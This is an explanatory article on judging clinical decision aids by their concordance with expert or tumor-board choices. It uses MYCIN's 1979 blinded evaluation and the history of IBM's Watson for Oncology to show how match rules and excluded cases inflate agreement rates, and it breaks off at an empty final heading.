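# Judging decision aids by their agreement with experts

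## Why decision aids are checked against expert choices

A decision aid is a tool that recommends an action in a particular case to the person making the decision. In medicine it is usually a program. A doctor enters the patient's age, test results and earlier treatments, and the program returns one treatment or a ranked list, which the doctor is free to ignore. Researchers have built such programs since at least the early 1970s. They have mostly judged the advice by how often experts chose the same thing, using that single percentage as the measure of the aid's quality.

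### One patient, two treatments

Suppose a 60-year-old woman has had surgery to remove a breast tumor. She could take hormone tablets alone, or have chemotherapy first and then take the tablets. Chemotherapy may lower the chance that the cancer returns, but it has side effects that she would avoid with tablets alone. Her hospital's tumor board, a meeting of specialists from several disciplines who agree on a cancer patient's treatment, chooses tablets alone. A decision aid using the same file recommends chemotherapy.

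Suppose she is alive and well six years later. This does not show that the board was right and the aid wrong, because she might have done equally well after chemotherapy. If the cancer instead returns in the third year, that does not show that the aid was right, because the cancer might have returned after chemotherapy too. Comparing the two pieces of advice on her case requires two outcomes, where an outcome is what happens to the patient after the decision. Let Y(tablets) be the number of years she lives on tablets alone and Y(chemotherapy) the number she would live with both treatments. The aid gave the better advice for length of life only if Y(chemotherapy) is larger than Y(tablets). However long doctors follow her, her medical record will contain only Y(tablets), because chemotherapy is the untaken option, an action that nobody chose and whose outcome nobody will therefore observe.

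One way to test a decision aid's advice is to compare patients who had chemotherapy with patients who did not. But doctors tend to give chemotherapy to women who have more dangerous tumors and are strong enough to bear it, so the two groups differ before treatment, and that may explain a difference in survival. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments by chance, but recurrence and death from cancer can take years to appear. By then, new drugs may have arrived and the aid's makers may have revised it, so the results may apply to a version that hospitals no longer use.

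### The vocabulary of agreement

Most evaluators avoid the wait by leaving outcomes out. They collect cases that experts have already decided, run each one through the aid and count how often the two coincide. A few terms describe the procedure:

- The reference decision is the expert choice, guideline or recorded treatment against which evaluators compare the aid. For the woman above it is tablets alone.
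- The match rule says when a recommendation counts as agreeing with the reference decision. A strict rule might demand the same drugs, and a loose one might accept any treatment that the aid lists as reasonable.
- A disagreement case is one in which the aid and the reference decision differ under the match rule.
- The agreement rate is the number of matching cases divided by the number of all cases compared. Medical papers call it concordance.

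Suppose a decision aid matches the tumor board's choice for 170 of 200 patients, an agreement rate of 85%, and every patient received the treatment the board chose. The hospital's records then show how those 170 patients fared on the treatment the aid recommended. The other 30 are the only patients whose treatment would have changed if the doctors had followed the aid, and the records don't show how they would have fared with that change.

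The agreement rate is a surrogate measure, meaning that it is easy to measure and is used in place of the outcome that matters. A claim that a high rate implies any benefit to patients needs its own argument.

### Diagnoses can be confirmed, treatment choices cannot

Agreement is a much more reliable measure when the advice is a diagnosis. For example, researchers can compare the results of a new blood test for liver disease with liver biopsies from the same patients. This example comes from *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by the developers of MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, on what they learned from testing it. Biopsies, operations and autopsies provide what they called a gold standard, a generally accepted correct answer, without the need for a panel of experts.

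The word "concordance" can mean agreement with a verified diagnosis or agreement with experts' choices, which invites confusion. In *AI-assisted vs. textbook-based vs. blended learning for acute abdomen diagnosis*, a study of emergency interns, diagnostic accuracy meant concordance between the intern's first impression and the final verified diagnosis, for conditions such as appendicitis and gastric perforation. An intern who disagreed with that diagnosis had probably made a mistake. When an aid disagrees with a tumor board, the aid or the board may be mistaken, or both treatments may be defensible.

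MYCIN's developers looked for a better standard than expert opinion but rejected the two they considered. The first was the bacterium that the laboratory eventually identified. They described a case in which the program recommends drugs against the four most likely bacteria, but the culture grows a rare fifth that the experts had not expected either. It is hard to say in what sense that advice was wrong. The second was the patient's recovery, but some patients die of overwhelming infection despite the best available treatment, and some improve on the wrong antibiotic. The developers therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

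### The blinded test of MYCIN

The developers' first two evaluations each used 15 cases of bloodstream infection, and in both the experts approved of about 75% of the program's advice. This discouraged the developers, who had wanted a majority of experts to approve in at least 90% of cases before any clinic used the program. They also doubted the method, because the evaluators knew they were grading a computer and some of their comments were about the proper place of computers in medicine. Nobody knew, also, what score the same judges would have given a good human doctor.

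The third evaluation dealt with both problems. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979, *Journal of the American Medical Association*) covered ten meningitis cases from a county hospital. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose difficult and varied cases. The team ran a written summary of each case through the program and gave the same summary to five infectious-disease faculty members at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, none of them connected with the project. MYCIN and the eight participants each chose a treatment, which, with the treatment the patient had actually received, made ten prescriptions per case.

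Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, then received the summaries and prescriptions in random order and a uniform format. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that a program had written any of them. Each specialist first gave his own recommendation, then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two grades counted as approval. The eight specialists rated ten prescribers on ten cases, for a total of 800 ratings. The last column below shows instead whether the treatment would have worked against the organism that doctors later identified.

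| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable (of 80) | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
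| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, while the five faculty members averaged 55.5%. It beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues reported a statistical test that rejects the idea that the evaluators rated all ten prescribers equally. That is not surprising, since a medical student came last, and it does not by itself show that MYCIN was better than the faculty. Ten cases are also very few, as the team acknowledged. It is fair to say that MYCIN was about as acceptable as a Stanford specialist on hard cases, which was a considerable result for a program of the 1970s.

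The last column shows why the team wanted expert judgment as well as the laboratory's answer. The lowest-rated faculty member never missed an organism, while the highest-rated missed one. The doctors who treated the patients never missed either, but they prescribed broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough. A score based only on whether the drugs covered the organism would favor broad prescribing because it would not count the side effects.

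A later analysis of the same ratings, which the developers included in *The Problem of Evaluation*, makes the human standard look less reliable. On average, two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. The evaluators approved 428 of the 800 prescriptions, a little over half, so two judges approving at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The developers checked whether a few odd cases or prescribers, strict and lenient graders, or rival schools of thought could account for the disagreement, but none of these explained much of it. They concluded that their 90% target may have been unrealistic.

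When an evaluator's own recommendation matched one of the ten prescriptions, MYCIN's developers also scored that evaluator by the other evaluators' ratings of the prescription. The evaluators averaged about 70%, and half scored higher than MYCIN. The developers suspected that these scores were too high because the evaluators could look through the ten prescriptions before making their own recommendations.

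### The same method today

Decision aids are still usually judged by their agreement with experts, at least in cancer treatment. Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023), in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, searched the medical database PubMed up to November 2022 and found 31 studies, with 16,472 participants, that compared a decision aid's cancer treatment plans with those of doctors or guidelines. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, did a larger systematic review, which gathers every study that meets preset criteria. They searched three databases on 3 February 2025 and included 59 studies with 23,158 patients.

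The increase comes partly from the wider search, since the newer collection contains several older studies that the earlier one lacks, and partly from new work. Fifteen of the 59 studies tested large language models, mostly versions of ChatGPT, and the 2023 collection has none of these. The largest group, 26 studies, tested IBM's Watson for Oncology.

Wu and colleagues' primary outcome was agreement, the proportion of cases in which the aid's recommendation matched a decision made by a tumor board or based on guidelines. The reference decision came from a tumor board in 41 of the studies. In most of the others, it was the treatment doctors had given in ordinary practice. The median study had 175 patients.

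Wu and colleagues report agreement rates from 23.2%, for Watson for Oncology on 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea, to 99%, for a German program called EasyOncology on 1,873 prostate cancer patients. Their tables also include lower rates for small groups, such as 11.9% for Watson on 42 gastric cancer patients in China and about 16% for ChatGPT-3.5 on ten breast cancer cases. They did not average the rates because the studies differed too much in patients, methods and ways of counting a match.

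The reviewers graded the studies with a checklist made for research on diagnostic tests, because they considered comparing an aid with a tumor board conceptually similar to measuring a test's accuracy. By that checklist, 24 studies were of high quality, 30 moderate and 5 low. The analogy is weakest where treatment differs from diagnosis. A high grade suggests that the researchers made the comparison carefully, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the board's choice was the better one.

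Only a few of the 59 studies looked at what happened to the patients, and those mainly measured survival. Wu and colleagues excluded any study that did not measure agreement or accuracy, such as a trial that reported only survival, so the collection does not represent all research on decision aids. It does show that researchers were still publishing many agreement studies more than four decades after MYCIN.

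### Why evaluators keep using it

The most obvious advantage of checking decision aids against expert choices is speed. A tumor board's decisions are already in the hospital's files, so a team can run several hundred old cases through an aid without waiting to see whether patients relapse or recover. Recruiting experts to judge cases is slower. In MYCIN's second evaluation, some specialists took more than a year to return their forms, even though the developers paid them a small fee. The third used only ten cases because the team could not ask experts to rate more than 100 prescriptions. Using recorded decisions avoids most of that delay and effort, which helps explain why cancer studies can include many more patients.

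Retrospective comparison with experts is also safe, because the patients have already been treated and the aid's advice never reaches them. It would be hard to defend letting a program guide the care of real patients, to learn whether they live longer, before anyone had checked that its advice was reasonable. Specialists can spot some kinds of bad advice immediately. In one of the MYCIN cases, every evaluator who suspected tuberculosis and prescribed for it rejected a prescription of two ordinary antibiotics.

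It seems fair to judge a decision by what the decider could have known. The experts work from the same file as the program, whereas the outcome also depends on luck and on facts that came to light later. For a single patient, an informed second opinion may well be a better guide to the quality of the advice than whether she survived.

MYCIN's developers listed nine steps for bringing such a program into use, and this kind of test, a structured evaluation of the program's advice, is the fourth. The fifth step tests whether doctors will accept the program, and the sixth is an extended period of use in one setting. Evaluators don't measure what changes when a large group of doctors adopts the program until the seventh. The developers knew of very few programs that had reached the fourth step.

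## How Watson for Oncology was built, sold and judged

MYCIN's developers wanted to compare the program with experts well before it went into general use. By contrast, IBM began selling Watson for Oncology around 2014, and the agreement studies it promoted came out in 2016 and 2017, when hospitals in several countries were already consulting the program about their patients.

Watson for Oncology took its name from the IBM computer that beat Ken Jennings, the most famous human champion, on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM's executives wanted to build a business on the publicity, and they chose health care, starting with cancer. For *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*, a New York Times article, Lohr (2021) interviewed more than a dozen current and former IBM managers and scientists. One of them, Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had recommended narrower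 uses, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, but his colleagues told him that he did not understand. Such predictions would have been much easier to check, because a patient who takes the drug either has the reaction or does not.

### Training by a few specialists

In 2012 IBM made a deal for doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer center in New York, to train Watson for Oncology. For each new patient, the program extracted facts from the medical record, including age, sex, type and stage of cancer, family history, test results and other illnesses. The doctor then checked these facts and added what was missing, according to Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela in *Ethics of medical AI*. Where a hospital had not linked the program to its records, someone had to type in the facts. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes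 a week on this before clicking "Ask Watson". Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a republication of a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, reports that a couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment should follow from them. The program also had access to more than 300 medical journals and 200 textbooks, but its literature search only added articles in support of the treatment. Some users assumed that the advice itself came from this literature, and a doctor at Jupiter told patients that it was like a worldwide consultation.

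STAT's reporters sat in on a training session for bladder cancer with five IBM engineers and three oncologists. The group discussed patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, but the surgeon said this seldom cures such patients and, in his experience, did not help them live longer. Another was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation specialist said that without evidence they could not know whether a treatment belonged in the top category. The program needed an answer anyway, so the doctors gave one and went on to the next scenario.

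The doctors who trained the program taught it their own preferences, not which patients had lived longer. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended this openly. He thought that where trials were lacking, the judgment of doctors who had treated vast numbers of patients was the next best thing, and he wanted hospitals with less experience of rare cancers to benefit from it. That is a reasonable position, but it means that the program's advice was expert opinion from the start, so an agreement study at another hospital largely compared the opinions of two groups of doctors.

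### Three categories of advice

The program sorted treatments into three color-coded categories: recommended (green), for consideration (orange or amber) and not recommended (red). Each category could hold several treatments. The doctor could open articles and a list of side effects for each treatment.

Di Nucci and colleagues quote an earlier analysis in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, in which Rosalind McDougall wrote that the program ranked the options by disease-free survival, the time that patients live without signs of the cancer. This sounds as if outcomes drove the advice, which is hard to reconcile with STAT's account of the training. Perhaps the doctors' preferences decided a treatment's color, and published survival figures decided its rank within that color.

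The articles Watson displayed did not explain its recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, sometimes asked for advice on a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Watson would recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug that he normally used only after such spread, and support this with a study of patients whose cancer *had* spread. Kang had no way to find out why it recommended the drug.

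### Agreement as a selling point

At a breast cancer symposium in San Antonio in 2016, S. P. Somashekhar, of the Manipal hospital group in India, presented a study in which the program had agreed with his hospital's tumor board in 90% of 638 cases. Andrew Norden, an oncologist, was then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, the company's medical division. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, he said that the researchers had designed the study to see how often the machine and the doctors would agree, not to prove either right or wrong. He also said that the 90% figure validated the system as useful.

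Norden was right about the design, but counting matches with the board does not show that the system is useful either, unless agreement is itself valuable to someone.

Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish two reasons for handing a task to a machine. In "strategic delegation" the machine is supposed to do the task better than people can. In "economic delegation" it only needs to do the task about as well, because it frees scarce people for other work. A program that matches a tumor board's recommendations within seconds could serve the economic purpose. Somashekhar told STAT that for every case his board discussed, there were five it had no time for.

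But IBM also advertised the strategic purpose, and agreement with experts is not evidence that the program served it. One IBM brochure described Watson for Oncology as "detecting patterns that humans may not have seen". If the program had found such patterns, and they had changed its advice, the evidence would have been in the cases where it disagreed with experts.

Fierce Biotech reports agreement rates of 80% for cancers that had not spread to other parts of the body and 45% for those that had. The average across both groups can't exceed 80%, so the headline figure of 90% must come from a looser definition of agreement or a different set of cases.

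The following year IBM published a blog post, *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, whose subtitle promised to explain why concordance studies matter. It gave agreement rates ranging from 96% for lung cancer at Manipal to 49% for certain gastric cancers at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea. IBM attributed the 49% to regional differences in treatment guidelines and drug availability, and added that the program's options could still be valuable to the doctors there. That explanation may well be correct. But if IBM treats high agreement as evidence that the program is good and attributes low agreement to regional differences, no agreement rate could count against the program.

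IBM's customer numbers also need careful reading. Fortune (2016) reported a claim, made at a demonstration that November, that about 100 hospitals were using the technology. The figure in the 2017 blog post was 55 organizations. By July 2018 the company's figure was 230 hospitals, but that number covered its oncology and genomics products together, as shown by the full sentence quoted in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018).

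### What hospitals told STAT in 2017

For a 2017 investigation, STAT interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and artificial intelligence experts. It found that all the studies of Watson for Oncology up to that point were conference abstracts, not full papers in peer-reviewed journals. With one exception, either a paying customer had run the study or IBM staff had co-written it. Most were agreement studies. In another agreement study, which was never published, doctors at a Copenhagen hospital agreed with the program in only about a third of cases, and the hospital then dropped it.

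STAT's reporters also watched the program being used at the hospital in Jupiter, one of only two in the United States that had adopted it. For a 73-year-old with lung cancer, it recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen, which would count as a success in an agreement study. One of the oncologists, Sujal Shah, said that the accompanying articles gave him more confidence in the choice, but that the program had not helped him make it and he had not learned anything new from it.

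Mark Kris, the lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, said his team could not revise the program nearly as fast as treatment guidelines could change. After a recent conference presentation, the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week. His team had to put in the new literature and new cases before it could revise the program.

Norden rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the product. He said nobody had ever done a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers, because their value was obvious, and he thought the value of bringing the best information to a medical decision was obvious too. The comparison fails because the benefit of a program's cancer advice is not obvious the way a parachute's is.

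### The slides of June and July 2017

Norden had been much less confident inside the company. He gave two slide presentations to Watson Health managers in June and July 2017, shortly before he left IBM. *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*, by Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz (STAT, July 2018), described parts of both. According to the slides, company specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

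According to the slides, much of the blame lay with the program's training. One or two doctors had trained it for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, which were patients they had invented with IBM's engineers. IBM had set the number of cases without advice from statisticians. By July 2017, the totals for eight cancers ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer.

Those numbers are small for the job. Suppose the right treatment depended only on four stages of disease, three levels of general health and five combinations of test results. There would be 60 kinds of patient, so 635 cases would provide about ten examples of each, and 106 would provide fewer than two. Real treatment choices depend on more factors than these.

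In one example from the slides, the program recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label carries a prominent warning that the drug can cause severe or fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously. Norden also noted that Memorial Sloan Kettering's recommendations differed in places from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines, which American oncologists use widely.

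A doctor at Jupiter had told IBM's executives, in cruder words, that the product was worthless. The doctor said the hospital had bought it for marketing and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision, and could not use it for most cases. Jupiter's tumor board appeared in the photograph on IBM's blog post about agreement.

According to one of the presentations, the agreement studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Norden expected informed customers to want evidence from prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, that the program improved compliance with guidelines, cut costs or raised the quality of care. He thought the program as it stood was unlikely to do any of these. He also warned that a rigorous study at that point, with the product already on sale around the world, could be "embarrassing at best".

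The byline on IBM's blog post gives only a title, deputy chief health officer, which Norden held. If he wrote the post, he was publicly praising the agreement studies at about the time he was criticizing their design to IBM's managers.

### What the documents establish

STAT saw parts of the slides, and nearly all later coverage relies on its article. The slides are good evidence of what a senior IBM doctor told his managers but weaker evidence of how the program performed. STAT did not report how many recommendations were unsafe or how many cases they came from.

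Memorial Sloan Kettering confirmed that Watson was trained on hypothetical cases. It said the trainers had started with historical patients in 2014, but that IBM had found synthetic cases, designed to represent groups of real patients, better suited to the purpose. There were sensible reasons to switch, since old records reflect old standards of care and show only the treatment each patient happened to receive. But IBM's executives had been giving customers a different impression. As late as 2018 John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, said at a company event that Watson had taken in all of the hospital's historical patients and results. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford specialist in medical data, told STAT that he would want to see some check that the synthetic cases were representative.

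The case of the bleeding patient is less clear. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing and that no real patient had received it. If so, the testing caught a dangerous error, as it should. Even so, the slides show that the program could still produce such advice years after IBM began selling it.

No source reports that the program harmed a patient. STAT wrote that the documents did not mention harm, but some of the coverage went further. Morris wrote that no patients were harmed, and Healthcare Dive attributed to STAT the claim that none had died. The hospitals were not running a study that would have detected harm, and a doctor who saw dangerous advice could ignore it.

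The quoted words don't go as far as claiming that IBM rigged its studies. STAT's summary was that IBM had designed them to produce favorable results, but the quotation says only that the design made negative findings unlikely, which could also result from a careless choice of method.

IBM did not answer these points one by one. It said it had improved the product in response to customers' feedback and new evidence, with 11 software releases in the past year, and had added national guidelines for several cancers. Some of the faults Norden described may therefore have been fixed before the public heard of them. IBM's reply included no comparison of the program before and after the changes.

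### The separate project at MD Anderson

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a Watson product different from Watson for Oncology, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which it was developing with IBM for its own use. Accounts of Watson's failure often include this project. The program was meant to recommend treatments based on patients' electronic records and the cancer literature. According to Lohr, it struggled with doctors' notes and could not access patient data after the hospital changed its records system. MD Anderson abandoned the project in 2016, after four years.

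A public audit found breaches of MD Anderson's purchasing rules. An IBM manager told BioWorld that the press coverage had been about procurement and did not assess the technology. BioWorld's *Watson Health uses ASCO as springboard in oncology sector* also credits the project with almost 90% accuracy, although it had switched from leukemia to lung cancer partway through. Whatever that figure measured, MD Anderson's experience is weak evidence about the quality of advice from the program that Memorial Sloan Kettering trained.

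### Why hospitals stopped using it

In August 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had halted or cut back their Watson cancer projects. *IBM Has a Watson Dilemma*, a blog post by pbokelly (2018), quotes the reasons the newspaper gave, based on dozens of interviews and documents. In many cases the tools added little value, and in some they were inaccurate. Watson had too little data on rare and recurring cancers, and treatments were changing faster than its trainers could update it.

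Kelly replied that the newspaper had ignored benefits to patients that IBM knew physicians around the world had described to the paper. HIStalk's *Morning Headlines 8/14/18* (2018) quotes the sentence. Physicians did describe benefits to both STAT and the Journal, but these were mostly saved time, better-informed patients and reassurance, and nobody had measured whether patients lived longer.

Song (2019) reported that Watson for Oncology was also quickly losing popularity in hospitals in South Korea, one of its main markets, although one of them, Konyang University Hospital, had just bought its sister product, Watson for Genomics. IBM discontinued the genomics product at the end of 2020 and had shelved Watson for Oncology by July 2021. Lohr reported that month that IBM, after spending more than $4 billion to acquire firms with medical data, was cutting back Watson Health and reviewing the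 division's future. IBM later gave up the division to concentrate on cloud computing and AI for business, as Medtech Insight reported in *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses*.

### What the agreement rates had not revealed

An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally, so the figures IBM promoted could not have shown whether the mismatches were dangerous. If the bleeding man had been one of 100 patients in an agreement study, and the program had matched the tumor board on 90 of the others, the rate would have been 90%. It would have been the same if the program had suggested a different but equally good drug for him.

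Concordance studies also could not show whether the program helped when its advice matched the doctors'. Vincent The, of MRDM, a Dutch company working with IBM to bring the program to hospitals in the Netherlands, told STAT in 2018 that his company was not interested in concordance. It wanted to know whether the program would challenge doctors' thinking, and he said the program was not yet at the level they needed.

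IBM responded to low agreement abroad by letting hospitals add local treatments and guidelines. But Nan Chen, who managed the program at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, said his doctors already knew their own treatments and saw little point in entering them into Watson just to have it recommend them. Copying local practice more closely would raise the program's agreement rate but leave doctors less to learn from it.

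Chen thought the adapted version was extremely valuable at a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists and in which his company owned a majority share. Doctors there followed the program's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. He may be right that their patients were better off than with a generalist's unaided choice. But comparing the program with that hospital's treatment records would show almost perfect agreement, because the doctors had based their decisions on the program.

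## Deciding what counts as a match

An agreement rate is the number of matches divided by the number of cases. Researchers choose which cases to include and which results count as matches, and these choices can change the rate by 30 percentage points or more for the same decision aid.

### Green only, or green and amber

A strict rule counts a patient as a match only if the tumor board chose a treatment in Watson for Oncology's green category ("recommended"). A loose rule also accepts the amber category ("for consideration"). *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies and reported 81.52% agreement under the loose rule and 52.74% under the strict one.

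The match rule accounts for only part of the gap between the strict and loose rates, because the strict rate covers 2,463 patients and the loose rate 1,807. The other 656 all come from one Korean study of colon cancer that grouped amber treatments with misses, so Zhou and colleagues could use it only for the strict rate. Seven of the nine studies reported every category separately. Of their 1,738 patients, 959 had a green treatment (55.2%) and another 503 had an amber one, which brings the loose rate to 84.1%. For the same patients, the loose rule therefore gives a match rate 29 percentage points higher than the strict rule.

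The 81.52% also looks like a mistake. Zhou and colleagues report 1,026 matches among 1,193 patients with stage I to III cancer, and 496 among 614 with stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. That makes 1,522 matches, or 84.2%, but they used 1,473 for their headline figure. The difference is small compared with the effect of the match rule.

Amber treatments also counted as matches in the Indian study that IBM promoted with a figure of 90%. Wu and colleagues' tables show that in the published version of that study, 62% of the 638 breast cancer patients matched on green and 31% on amber, so a third of the matches were treatments that the program had placed in its second category. The effect was larger at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) found 41.5%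 agreement on green alone for 65 patients with advanced gastric cancer, and 87.7% with amber included. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) found 46.4% and 87.0% for 69 colorectal cancer patients at the same hospital.

There is a decent case for the loose rule, since several treatments are often defensible and IBM meant both green and amber to be acceptable. The loose rate is roughly how often the program would have rated the board's choice acceptable. The strict rate is closer to how often it would have led a doctor to the same choice, which matters more at a hospital with no cancer specialist to choose among the amber options.

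### Partial matches

Some evaluators give credit for getting part of a treatment right. In *Lung Cancer Assistant*, Sesen, Peake and colleagues (2014) tested a British program of the same name that recommends treatments in two ways. One part applies 84 rules taken from four sets of guidelines and recommends the treatment with the most support. The other uses a probabilistic model built from national audit records to estimate each patient's chance of surviving a year under each treatment, and recommends the treatment with the highest chance.

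The team compared the top recommendation from each part with the treatment recorded for 4,020 patients. They counted a partial match when the recommendation included the recorded treatment or overlapped with it.

| Part of the program | Exact matches | Exact and partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline rules | 57% | 79% |
| Probabilistic model | 27% | 76% |

The guideline part is far ahead of the probabilistic model when only exact matches count, but the two are almost level when partial matches count too. The probabilistic model recommended surgery for nearly every patient, often combined with chemotherapy, and never recommended chemotherapy or radiotherapy alone. Most of these patients had had surgery, so a plan that included it usually matched the record at least partly.

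In a common kind of partial match, the program recommended surgery followed by chemotherapy and the patient had surgery alone. Whether to add chemotherapy is a serious question for the patient. In the first section's breast cancer example, the aid and the board disagreed only about chemotherapy, and this rule would have counted the case as a partial match.

A finer scale can show such differences. Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018), in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, argued that a yes-or-no match does not measure agreement adequately. They invented 190 colon cancer patients to cover every branch of the Dutch guideline, and scored Watson from −2 to +2 on each possible treatment, giving each patient a total between −12 and +12. They also red-flagged the 69 cases in which Watson recommended chemotherapy that the guideline did not call for, and orange-flagged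 the 96 in which it listed such chemotherapy for consideration. Researchers take a similar approach when they score free-text advice with a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts.

### The cases that drop out

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, give enough detail to show how much the agreement rate depends on its denominator. They identified 373 gastric cancer patients whom the tumor board at a hospital in Qingdao, China, had evaluated. They removed 63 whose kind of case Watson did not support, then 75 with incomplete records, and compared the remaining 235. The board's treatment was green for 101 of these patients, amber for 27 and red for 16. Watson did not list the board's treatment for the other 91.

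| What counts as a match | Matches | Cases | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green only | 101 | 235 | 43.0% |
| Green or amber | 128 | 235 | 54.5% |
| Green or amber, with unsupported cases as misses | 128 | 298 | 43.0% |
| Green or amber, plus one local drug regimen | 183 | 235 | 77.9% |

Tian and colleagues reported 54.5% as their main result. They also used the match to divide the patients for a comparison of survival. The 298 in the third row is the 235 plus the 63 unsupported cases. The third row has the same rate as the first by coincidence.

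Whether to count an unsupported case as a miss depends on how the agreement rate will be used. If Watson returns no advice, it has not given bad advice, so marking it wrong seems unfair. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the program cares about all its patients, including those the program can't advise on. The simplest solution is to report both the share of cases the aid can handle and its agreement rate on those cases.

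Other Watson studies show similar gaps. In *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Real Clinical Practice*, Zou, Tang and colleagues (2020) enrolled 300 women with cervical cancer. Watson supported 246 of them and matched clinical practice for 179, which is 72.8% of the supported cases and 59.7% of all cases. In *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) reported 65.8% agreement for lung cancer, or 98 of 149 cases. Including the 33 unsupported patients would lower that to 53.8%. These patients were probably not typical, since 14 of them had cancer that had progressed after targeted therapy, and a doctor might well want a second opinion on such cases.

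Missing data can exclude far more cases. Sesen and colleagues had 126,986 patient records and tested the Lung Cancer Assistant on the 4,020, about 3%, that had a curative treatment plan and no missing data. The program may do equally well on the rest, but the 57% and 79% agreement rates don't measure that.

Exclusions can also raise the match rate directly. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), an IBM-funded study from Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok, included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand. If the doctor's treatment matched any of the green options, the researchers recorded the pair as identical. They left out pairs in which Watson offered several green options and none matched, because repeated comparisons of one patient might have revealed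 which treatment came from Watson. That is a reasonable precaution for a blinded review, but it removes only mismatches. Of the 313 remaining pairs, 53% were identical, 60% were identical or equally acceptable to a panel of oncologists, and 70% were identical or both acceptable.

### Crediting treatments that the aid did not offer

The highest Qingdao figure, 77.9%, is for a hypothetical version of Watson. Fifty-five patients had received S-1 plus oxaliplatin, a drug combination common in China that Watson could not recommend. Tian and colleagues calculated that agreement would reach 77.9% if IBM added it. This is useful because it shows that a single gap accounts for about half of the 107 mismatches. But anyone who quotes 77.9% as Watson's agreement rate is assuming that the updated program would have recommended the combination to exactly those 55 patients.

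Liu and colleagues made a similar calculation for lung cancer, which raised agreement from 65.8% to about 93%, but theirs is harder to accept. It counts as matches 34 patients who had chemotherapy and radiotherapy one after the other when Watson recommended giving them together. Watson had rated the hospital's treatment red in 44 of the study's 51 mismatches and had not listed it in the other seven, so at least 27 of these 34 patients had a treatment that Watson advised against. Sesen and colleagues note that almost all the trials comparing the two schedules found longer survival when patients had both treatments together. Liu and colleagues reply that Chinese patients often cannot tolerate that, and they may be right, but the hospital and Watson still disagree about how to treat these patients.

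The rule for a match sometimes seems to change within a paper. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, on advanced lung cancer in China, reports an overall agreement rate of 73.3% (121 of 165 patients). Another 28 patients had received one of two drugs that were approved in China but missing from Watson, and counting them as matches would raise the rate to 90.3%. The study also reports rates of 93.6% for men and 85.7% for women. Both are above 73.3%, so the breakdown by sex apparently uses the looser rule.

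### Who fills in the form

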